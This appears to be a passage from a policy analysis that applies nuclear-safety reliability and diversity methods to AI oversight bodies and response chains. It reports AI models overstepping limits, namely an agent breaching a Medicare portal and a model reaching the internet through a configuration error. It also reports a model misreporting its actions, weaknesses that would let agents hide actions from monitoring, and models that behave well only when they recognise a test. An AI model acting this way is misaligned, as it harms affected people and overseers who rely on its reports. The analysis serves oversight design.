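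Reviewers with different designs may also miss the same cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The language models repeated 96% of the errors that Jev made with the most confidence. If the errors had been independent, about half would have matched. Selecting Jev's most confident errors makes the comparison deliberately severe, but those are the cases in which an oversight body would be least likely to ask for a second opinion.

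### From judges to organisations

These results weaken one apparent safeguard in oversight, the use of models from different companies. Suppose the contracted tester grades with one company's model and the government institute with another's. The coupling checklist would record different manufacturers, but both graders might pass the same harmful answer. Ghanem makes a similar point about IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that judges a checker's independence by its technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations could meet all three conditions while using the same model, or different models trained on the same data. Ghanem concludes that engineers should measure independence for each pair of checkers rather than infer it from an organisation chart.

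But the bodies that use these judges may be more or less correlated than the judges themselves. A grader is only one part of an assessment, because staff also decide which dangers to test for, design the tests, question the results and read some of the transcripts. If two bodies run different tests, their graders never see the same answers, and a shared weakness may cause different misses or none. But the judges in these studies received the evidence they needed, while bodies that rely on the same developer may all lack it. People who exchange drafts or know one another's conclusions can also influence each other, which separate judges cannot.

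The errors also differ. When a judge picks the wrong one of two answers, the error is not necessarily a miss, because the experiments count harmless answers marked as harmful as well as harmful answers that pass. Researchers could also give judges a thousand items with known answers, while an oversight body may assess only a few models a year and never learn what it overlooked. In addition, nobody selected answers to fool the judges in these measurements.

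People also make correlated errors. Kohli's corresponding figures were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. If that difference carried over to oversight, a human reviewer would add more independence than another grading model, but annotators labelling sentences resemble a government institute hardly more than the models do. Even for software, where controlled experiments are possible, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the actual level of dependence is hard to assess.

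### Dependence levels for human checkers

Nuclear analysts also lacked data about people who check one another's work. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC, therefore offers five levels of dependence. The analyst chooses a level by judgement, and a formula converts the second checker's ordinary miss rate, P, into the miss rate when the first checker has missed the problem. The last two columns give the results for two bodies with a miss rate of 0.2 each.

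| Level of dependence | Formula | Second body's miss rate after a miss by the first | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

Each of the middle formulas is a weighted average of two cases: the second checker is certain to repeat the first one's miss, or it works independently. The first case has a weight of one in twenty at low dependence, one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. This limits how much a better second checker can help. At low dependence, even one that almost never missed anything by itself would still miss 5% of what the first had missed, and at high dependence it would miss 50%.

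The levels are convenient because an analyst can use them without any record of joint misses. But the fractions are conventions, and nobody has checked them against oversight bodies. An analyst using THERP also looks mainly at the checkers and their circumstances, such as how similar they are and how close together they work in time and place. Two bodies with different staff, working months apart in different countries, would probably rate as zero or low. But in the example with hard dangers, such bodies have a conditional miss rate of 0.55, which is close to the high level.

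The gap widens as the number of bodies grows, because each further miss makes it more likely that the danger is hard to detect. If an analyst applied high dependence to every body after the first, the joint miss rate for four bodies would be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.043, about half of the 0.082 that difficulty alone produces in the example. To correct for this, the analyst would have to raise the dependence level with each added body, or set it separately for the kinds of danger that testers have found hardest to detect.

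## Nuclear tests of diversity applied to oversight bodies

Oversight bodies that work in the same way tend to struggle to detect the same dangers, so a good partner for an existing body works differently. When a nuclear plant proposes a backup for a computerised safety system, regulators have to decide whether the two systems differ enough, since one software error could disable every copy of a program at once. They cannot reliably calculate this, so they compare the systems feature by feature. An analyst can compare oversight bodies in the same way.

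### Six kinds of difference

Diversity is the use of different means to perform the same safety function, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. Preckshot's 1994 guide for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, also known as NUREG/CR-6303, divides diversity into six attributes and ranks the possible differences within each.

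| Attribute | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangements of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
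| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed through different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | The same quantity sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

A different brand name is weak evidence of diversity, because two suppliers may put their own labels on the same circuit board. Preckshot also warns that diversity does not guarantee quality. A company new to nuclear safety may well differ from the existing supplier, but it may also make basic mistakes that an experienced company would avoid. Diversity also cannot replace independence. If two very different systems depend on each other, the analyst assumes that they fail together.

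The guide also explains how to combine the attributes. An analogue system easily counts as a diverse backup for a digital one. Two digital systems with different hardware from different makers count as diverse if their software differs, or if they differ somewhat in both function and signal. If one company built both systems on similar hardware, they would probably need different software and either a different function or a different signal.

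In this method, the analyst divides the system into blocks, the smallest units whose internal faults should not spread, and assumes that all identical blocks fail at once in the most harmful credible way. The analyst then checks whether the rest of the plant can cope, without having to predict particular software errors. For AI, an analyst could assume that every body that judges models by their behaviour in tests has passed a dangerous model, and ask which of the remaining bodies could still catch it. The analyst wouldn't need to know any body's miss rate to do this.

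### How much diversity is enough

Power companies that applied the 1994 guide typically concluded that human diversity was the only attribute they could claim without much regulatory uncertainty. Oversight bodies would also be tempted to rely on human diversity, because it is easier to show that two organisations are separate than that their methods differ.

The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), also known as NUREG/CR-7007, tries to settle how much diversity is enough. It splits equipment into the manufacturer and the hardware that processes the logic, and renames the human and software attributes "life-cycle" and "logic". That makes seven attributes, with 25 criteria between them. It also describes three acceptable strategies, based on practice in other industries and in nuclear plants abroad:

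- **Different technologies.** Sizewell in Britain has a computerised protection system and an analogue backup.
- **Different approaches within one technology.** Olkiluoto 3 in Finland backs up general-purpose processors with programmable logic chips.
- **Different architectures within one approach.** A plant might use two unlike microprocessors.

For other combinations, the NRC report provides a scoring method that weights each criterion by its rank. In an attribute with three criteria, the weights are 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167, and in one with four they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The method also weights each attribute by how often 15 existing strategies used its criteria.

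| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 |
| Signal | 0.867 |
| Logic | 0.733 |
| Life-cycle | 0.683 |
| Logic-processing equipment | 0.644 |
| Function | 0.600 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.250 |

For each attribute, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria that a design meets and multiplies the sum by the attribute's weight. The analyst then adds the results for all the attributes and multiplies by 100. For example, a backup that senses a different quantity through a different physical effect earns about 43 points (0.867 × 0.5 × 100). The 15 strategies averaged 271 points, so dividing a design's total by 271 compares it with the average. On that scale, a backup shutdown system of a generic Westinghouse design scored 1.07, and a backup proposed for another American plant scored 1.24.

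These scores measure resemblance to past practice. The method assumes that engineers use the most effective kinds of diversity most often, but they may also choose what is cheap or customary. The NRC report acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify the effect of diversity. If an analyst derived weights from current practice in AI oversight, separate organisations would probably get a high weight because they are common, and evidence from outside the developer would get a low one because it is rare. The score would then favour the arrangements in which oversight bodies are most likely to miss the same problems.

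### What the US rules require and allow

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff who review digital control systems, warns that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that it should not be the sole basis for a claim of adequate diversity. It sets out a four-point policy that the agency's commissioners approved in 2023:

1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the system's importance to risk warrants.
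2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. The applicant must show that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. Otherwise the plant must have a diverse backup.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that the same cause is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant proposes an alternative that is just as safe.

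The 1993 policy was stricter because it required a diverse backup wherever a postulated failure could disable a safety function. Under both versions, the backup may do the same job or a different one, and it may have a lower safety grade if its quality is good enough. It may also be a human operator if there is time to act. But the applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to defeat both systems. A similar rule for AI would require anyone who relied on a second assessor to explain in writing why that assessor was unlikely to miss the same problems as the first.

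An applicant can also use diversity within a system to rule out a common-cause failure. The NRC says the diverse parts must then not share resources or engineering tools whose failure could affect both. METR and the government unit that uses its Hawk software would have trouble meeting this condition if both used Hawk to test the same model.

### Two pairs of oversight bodies

The table compares a contracted tester with a government institute, then with a whistleblower channel, which is a protected way for a developer's staff to report concerns to an outside body. The entries are judgements about typical bodies of each kind, and a particular pair might differ.

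| Attribute | Tester and institute | Tester and whistleblower channel |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Similar if both test behaviour; more diverse if one studies the model's internal workings | Very different: experiments and first-hand observation |
| Equipment | Different if they built their own benchmarks and use unlike grading models | Very different: the channel needs no test equipment |
| Function | The same: both look for dangers | Nearly the same: both bring dangers to light |
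| Human | Separate organisations, perhaps with the same specialists | Different people, though the staff may share the developer's assumptions |
| Signal | Similar if the developer supplies the model and documents to both | Different if staff saw the problem themselves; the same if they only repeat a document the tester has read |
| Software or logic | Different if they set their own thresholds for danger | Different: a fixed threshold and personal judgement |

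The tester and the institute resemble two digital systems from different makers. They have the same function and largely the same signal, so under Preckshot's rule their diversity depends mostly on their logic. If they run similar tests and apply similar thresholds, they don't count as diverse.

The whistleblower channel differs from the tester in more ways than the institute does, but it may be much less reliable, because somebody has to notice the danger, recognise its importance and be willing to report it. Suppose the tester misses 0.2 of dangers and the institute misses 0.55 of those, as in the earlier example with hard dangers. Together they miss 0.11. If the channel misses 0.7 of dangers, independently of the tester, then the tester and the channel together miss 0.14. The more diverse pair therefore performs worse, and would do better only if the channel missed less than 0.55 of dangers.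 Independence is also a generous assumption, because nobody at the developer will have noticed some of the dangers that the tester misses.

#### Evidence that the developer does not supply

A different signal, in AI oversight, would be evidence that reaches a body without passing through the developer. Preckshot's three ranks translate fairly well:

- **Lowest.** The institute repeats the tester's kind of measurement on the same model, through the same access.
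- **Middle.** The institute measures something else through the same access. It might study whether the model recognises tests, for example, while the tester measures its skill at cyberattacks.
- **Highest.** The institute uses evidence of another kind from another source, such as network records held by a hosting company, reports from organisations that a model has attacked, or first-hand accounts from staff.

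Buying and testing the commercial product would avoid the developer's special arrangements for testers, but the developer would still control the model and its safeguards. Reports from victims are more independent but may arrive too late to prevent serious harm.

Signal diversity matters most when the danger distorts the evidence. Preckshot describes failures in which accident conditions change how sensors respond, so that they give misleading readings. These failures are unpredictable, and the recommended defence is another way of detecting the event. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test presents much the same problem. More behavioural tests may only repeat the misleading result, whereas records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use might contradict it.

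#### Limiting exposure instead of finding flaws

A different function would be to limit the harm from an undetected flaw. For instance, a developer could release a model to a few hundred users first, or keep it off the internet. Functional diversity was the most common approach among the nuclear plants abroad that the NRC report covers. In oversight, it would not change the joint miss rate but could make a missed danger less likely to end in catastrophe. In the fault tree, harm would then require both a joint miss and a failure of the limit.

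The limit adds little if it depends on the tests it is meant to back up. For example, safeguards that developers apply only after a model crosses a capability threshold may never take effect if the tests miss the capability. A limit would be a better backup if it applied to every new model by default and the developer had to justify lifting it. Even then, evidence from the same faulty tests could persuade everyone to lift it too early.

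### Institutional strength in depth

The diversity attributes compare two systems at a time. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27, 2017) applies similar ideas to all the institutions that keep a country's reactors safe. The International Nuclear Safety Group, the agency's expert panel, wrote the report.

The IAEA panel was responding to the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. Japan had an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews, including one of its regulatory system in 2007, but these did not prevent the accident. The panel cites earlier findings that Japanese organisations shared a basic assumption that their plants were safe, so their staff tended not to challenge the level of safety. A shared belief like this is also a coupling factor.

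INSAG-27 proposes "institutional strength in depth". A robust system should withstand one participant's inattention to safety, and no single cause should make all its parts fail. The model has three subsystems, each independent but open to questions from the others.

| Subsystem | Layers in nuclear safety | Nearest AI counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | The operator's own checks; pressure from the rest of the national industry; peer reviews by the international industry; reviews by outside bodies such as the IAEA | Developers' safety teams; the Frontier Model Forum; METR's review of four developers |
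| Regulator | Technical staff, internal processes, leadership and external peer reviews | The European AI Office; in part, government institutes that test models |
| Stakeholders | Government, parliament, workers, the public, the media and pressure groups | Much the same groups, with whistleblowers and outside researchers |

The IAEA panel expects a plant operator to have technical competence, several checks on each safety decision, active board oversight and a culture in which workers report problems. It also wants an internal safety watchdog that does not report to the managers who run the plant. An analyst applying this to an AI developer could ask whether the safety team reports to the executive responsible for the release date. If it does, commercial pressure could compromise both the decision to release and the check on it.

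AI oversight looks weakest in the regulatory subsystem and at the interfaces. INSAG-27 assumes a regulator that can stop an operator's work, but METR's pilot relied on negotiated agreements and the White House accord is voluntary. The interfaces should be open, but Brundage and colleagues found that developers can influence the publication of outside assessments. This leaves parliaments and the public with little independent evidence to challenge either the developer or its assessor. The result would differ by jurisdiction, since the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office a firmer legal footing.

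INSAG-27 requires all three subsystems to be "strong", which the panel defines as competent and willing both to challenge others and to accept challenge. It does not specify how many layers are enough, how to measure their strength or how to weigh an able regulator against a poorly informed public. A simple count of layers would have made Japan look well protected before 2011. The panel asked the IAEA to develop formal guidelines and use them in peer reviews.

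The follow-up, the IAEA's *Institutional Strength in Depth in the Nuclear Industry to Sustain Operational Excellence* (2023), is mainly for senior managers at companies that own or operate plants. It covers topics such as leadership, decision-making and independent oversight, suggests ways to find gaps, and collects examples of good practice. Its recommendations are expert opinion and do not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. An analyst can use the model to find a missing layer or a closed interface in AI oversight, but not to certify that the whole arrangement is strong enough.

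### A simple check that may be perfect

In one case, an analyst can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two systems fail independently. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, who study software reliability, analysed this case, in which a complex channel is backed by one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

Suppose that an oversight body misses 0.2 of dangers, and that there is a probability of 0.3 that the simple channel behind it is imperfect. Both numbers are again invented. A danger can get past both only if the body misses it and the simple channel is imperfect. Whether the channel is imperfect depends on how somebody built it and does not vary from one danger to the next. If the body's miss rate is known, learning that the channel is imperfect therefore doesn't change the chance that the body will miss a randomly chosen danger. Hence

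joint failure rate ≤ 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect channel misses every danger the body misses, when it might stop some of them. The 0.3 is not a miss rate; if the second channel were another oversight body that missed 0.3 of dangers, the two together could miss as much as 0.2.

The result holds only if each channel can prevent the harm on its own. The simple channel must also have a precisely defined job and a real chance of never failing at it. Finally, the body's miss rate must apply to the dangers it will actually face, which it might not if somebody chose those dangers to get past the tests.

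The analyst's doubts about the two numbers must also be unrelated. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the favourable case, the body misses 0.1 of dangers and the simple channel has a 0.1 chance of being imperfect. In the unfavourable case, these figures are 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but the limit on the joint failure rate is the average of 0.01 and 0.15, which is 0.08. A mistaken idea of what makes AI dangerous could link the doubts this way by misleading both the body and whoever designed the simple channel.

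Most governance rules fail these conditions. A review board exercises judgement, so nobody could plausibly claim that it will never be wrong. A rule that restricts only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is simple, but if smaller models can also be dangerous, its probability of imperfection is 1 and the limit on the joint failure rate stays at 0.2. A single wrongly granted waiver also makes a rule imperfect. A total ban on release might be close to perfect against harms caused by release, but it would also block every safe model.

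Narrow technical limits are more promising. A test environment with no physical connection to any outside network could completely stop models from reaching real systems over the internet during tests. It would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but it would also have ruled out the UK AI Security Institute's more realistic tests, and it would not address dangers that appear after release.

Someone would still have to justify the 0.3. The NRC position indicates how strong the evidence might need to be. It allows testing to rule out a common-cause failure only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. For an automatic release lock with eight yes-or-no inputs, engineers could check all 256 combinations. For a disconnected test environment, they could inspect many supposedly isolated environments and record how often they found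 an overlooked connection.

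## Detecting a danger and acting on it

An automatic release lock or a disconnected test environment protects people without anyone making a decision. In most oversight, however, a body that finds a danger has to tell somebody with the power to stop or restrict the model, and that person has to do so. Oversight can therefore fail either because every body misses the danger or because at least one detects it and no effective action follows.

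### Adding response to the calculation

Let the response failure be the share of detected dangers that nobody acts on effectively. Then

total failure = joint miss rate + (1 − joint miss rate) × response failure

The formula doesn't assume that misses and failed responses are independent, because the response failure covers only dangers that some body has detected.

In the beta-factor example, the four bodies had a joint miss rate of 0.06. If the response to a detected danger fails with probability 0.3, also an invented number, the total probability of failure is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.342.

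| Change | Joint miss rate | Response failure | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.342 |
| Halve the joint misses | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.321 |
| Eliminate the joint misses | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Halve the response failure | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.201 |

Halving the response failure rate would reduce total failure far more than perfect detection would. In this formula, halving the larger of the two rates always reduces the total more, although one may be much harder to halve than the other. Adding the fourth body, which only slightly lowers the joint miss rate, reduces total failure only from 0.344 to 0.342.

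A response failure probability of 0.3 is plausible because a response is usually a chain of steps. Somebody must pass on the warning, a person with authority must believe it, that person must decide to act, and the action must work. If each step fails one time in ten when the earlier ones have succeeded, the response fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Detection benefits from redundancy because only one of the four bodies has to succeed, whereas a response fails if any of its four steps fails.

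Several detectors may also depend on the same response. A safety team, a contracted tester and a government institute can each find a danger in an unreleased model, but they may all have to persuade the same executives to hold the model back. Once anyone has detected the danger, the executives' failure to act is a minimal cut set by itself in the fault tree. Extra detectors can still help if executives find it harder to dismiss several warnings than one. But extra detectors may also report more borderline findings, which are easier to dismiss.

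### The Salem breakers

A reactor shuts down in an emergency when control rods drop into its core. Engineers call this a trip or scram. At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, the automatic system tripped the reactor by opening two circuit breakers, though the NRC notes that opening either one would have been enough. On 25 February 1983, during startup, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

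The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that should have opened the breakers. Detection had worked. The common-cause failure was in the response, so more sensors would only have sent more signals to the same two breakers.

Investigators then realised that both breakers had also failed on 22 February. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* recounts that the control room's indications and computer data had shown the first failure, but workers did not notice it and restarted the plant. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then. Plants had earlier reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed, and the NRC had issued notices about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. The NRC treats one of the two breaker trains as failed in its analysis of a trip at Salem's second reactor on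 6 January 1983.

In July the agency sent every US reactor licensee its *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. Among other things, plants had to:

- analyse each unplanned shutdown and decide whether a restart was safe, with enough recorded data to diagnose the cause
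- test safety equipment after maintenance and before returning it to service
- test the trip system while the reactor was running, with separate tests of its diverse features

Plants built by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox also had to connect the automatic signal to a second mechanism, the shunt trip. The operators' manual trip had worked at Salem because it used this mechanism, which the automatic signal was not yet connected to. NRC staff also proposed an amendment to the rule on such events that would add more diversity to the Westinghouse trip system. In 1992 the NRC's supplement to *Required Actions* withdrew two requirements, life testing of the breakers and their periodic replacement, as no longer necessary.

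The equivalent of the shunt trip in AI oversight would be a second actor that receives the same warning and can act on it. If each actor independently fails to respond to a detected danger with probability 0.3, the probability that both fail to respond is 0.09, and total failure drops from 0.342 to about 0.145. If half of each actor's failures share a cause with the other's, total failure is about 0.22. The shunt trip is limited because it opens the same breakers. Similarly, a regulator that orders a company to withdraw a model depends on the company to carry out the order.

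Testing the response is an easier lesson to apply from Salem. A developer could rehearse withdrawing a model from its products to learn how long that takes before a real danger requires it.

### Who can stop or restrict a model

As of December 2026, developers have the most direct control, since they can stop training a model, keep it from users or switch it off. Their own frameworks set out when they should do so. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

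OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. At Salem, by contrast, the NRC did its own evaluation before the reactor restarted.

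The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest existing counterpart to a second trip mechanism. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power over a model that a company uses only internally is much less certain.

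US states have weaker tools. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that does not follow its framework. The law does not let an official order a dangerous model off the market. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

A state can also go to court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and later asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This route requires convincing a judge as well.

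### The Medicare portal

The case with the best public record of each step took place in Australia. Its timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Dates are in Australian time.

1. **19 June.** An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.
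2. **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security staff documented the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
3. **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
4. **11 September.** Staff first saw the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
5. **15 September.** Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability.
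6. **19 September.** The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach, nine days after the email.

OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the incident. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the response "was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

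Both detection and response were weak. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review. Services Australia had not found it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

After detection, news of the breach took at least another 38 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days. Detection took longer, but the delay in the response is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach and only had to tell someone. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged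 to the Australian parliament that notifying anyone was at their discretion.

The government now plans to make reporting compulsory and to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. A reporting duty would have shortened the 29 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI knew or the nine days the warning took to travel through the government.

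### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it did not meet the company's standard.

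Neither detection nor response was weak here, at least for the dangers that OpenAI found. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference, on the day that Anthropic released a new model. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own tests at a commercial cost.

It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and made the decision, so a mistake in its idea of acceptable behaviour could have affected all three. The response also covered only the model's release. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for further training, and the Medicare breach involved a model that the company had never released.

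### Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The change did not involve a particular danger. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

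The response is the weak part, because the same test finding might now lead to a pause in one year and not in another. Suppose Anthropic's probability of failing to respond were 0.1 when it had a significant lead and 0.5 when it did not. If the two situations were equally common, the average would be 0.3, and an analyst who used it would underestimate the danger during a close race. A close race might also cause testers to miss more dangers, by leaving them less time.

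A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the condition would work poorly as a general rule. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted it, at most one would pause. A close race could then disable every developer's response at once, just as poor maintenance disabled both breakers at Salem.

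### The cost of false alarms

More detectors also mean more work for whoever has to respond. Suppose that each of the four bodies wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, independently of the others. At least one of them will then flag 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of safe systems. Shared causes greatly weaken detection, but they would lower this figure. If the four bodies always wrongly flagged the same systems, it would stay at 10%.

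Consider 1,000 systems, of which one in ten carries a danger, as in the earlier illustration. The miss rates come from the beta-factor example.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous systems flagged, of 100 | Safe systems flagged, of 900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, acting alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Any one of four bodies | 94 | 310 | 23% |
| At least two of four bodies | 93 | 47 | 66% |

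Going from one body to four catches 14 more dangerous systems but adds about 220 false alarms. An executive who has seen three out of four alarms come to nothing may well take the next one less seriously. With one body and a 0.3 probability of response failure, the probability of total failure is 0.44. With four bodies, total failure becomes just as likely if the probability of response failure rises to about 0.40, so a fairly modest loss of trust would cancel the benefit of the three extra bodies.

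In the table, requiring two bodies to agree removes most of the false alarms and misses only one more danger in a hundred. It misses so few because, in the beta-factor model, when one or two bodies miss a danger for reasons specific to them, at least two others nearly always catch it. The trade-off is worse if bodies miss dangers together because those dangers are hard to detect. In the earlier example with hard dangers, the same rule would raise the joint miss rate from 0.082 to 0.122, since often only one body catches a hard danger and no other can confirm it.

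A developer could instead match the response to the strength of the warning. One alarm might delay a release for a few days while a second team checks the finding, and only a confirmed danger would block it. The check has to be quick, and the Medicare case suggests this is difficult. Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to confirm a warning that came from the company responsible for the breach.

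Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Earlier notice would have helped in June's breach, but notices based on partial information will more often be wrong or trivial. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and each organisation needs someone who can quickly judge which notices matter.

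## Actors who choose where oversight fails

The methods described so far were developed for equipment, which does not choose when it fails, but some parties under AI oversight can influence where that oversight fails. A developer may select who evaluates its model and which evidence the evaluator sees, and a capable model may behave differently during a test. If either can steer a danger to where the oversight bodies are weakest, an average joint miss rate understates the risk.

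Suppose the four bodies check for five equally common kinds of danger, and the probability that all four miss it is 0.01 for the first kind, 0.01 for the second, 0.02 for the third, 0.02 for the fourth and 0.24 for the fifth. These figures, like all those for oversight bodies below, are invented. The average is 0.06, as in the beta-factor example. But an actor who knows the rates and can choose the kind of danger will choose the fifth, and get past all four bodies with probability 0.24.

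Usually only some dangers would involve an actor who chooses where oversight fails. If those dangers make up a share s of the total, the joint miss rate is 0.06 + 0.18s, so it doubles from 0.06 to 0.12 when s rises from zero to one third.

The average also depends on how common each kind of danger has been. If the fifth kind had made up one danger in a hundred, and the others had shared the rest equally, the average would be about 0.017. Anyone relying on that figure would see little reason to get better at detecting the fifth kind, even though that kind may be rare only because nobody has tried it.

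### A firm that adapted to a known test

Volkswagen did something similar with car emissions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The first were 2009 models, and the agency did not issue a notice of violation until September 2015. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

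According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests that both the EPA and the California Air Resources Board required. The second regulator added little protection because the software reacted to the test itself, regardless of which regulator required it. A beta factor estimated from honest manufacturers' mistakes would have been far too low for Volkswagen, which deliberately turned the shared test procedure into a common cause of failure.

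Evidence from cars in use exposed the scheme. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to a 2014 study in which West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised doubts about Volkswagen diesels' emissions in everyday driving. A week after notifying Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its compliance checks.

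The case also shows a gap in the earlier fault tree, whose top event is that all four bodies miss a danger. Some Volkswagen staff knew about the software. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet, relaying the Justice Department's account, describes employees designing and testing it and disagreeing about the project at a meeting. If a developer hides a danger that its own team has found, the top event does not occur, and the calculation counts the failure only as a failed response.

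An analyst can fix this with a second fault tree, whose top event is that all three outside bodies miss a danger the developer knows about. In the earlier example, unrepresentative evidence caused all three to miss the danger, and it occurred by accident with probability 0.05. Adding the cases where each body misses the danger for its own reasons brings the probability of the top event to about 0.058. If the developer deliberately supplies unrepresentative evidence, that probability is 1.

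### The dispute over terrorism risk

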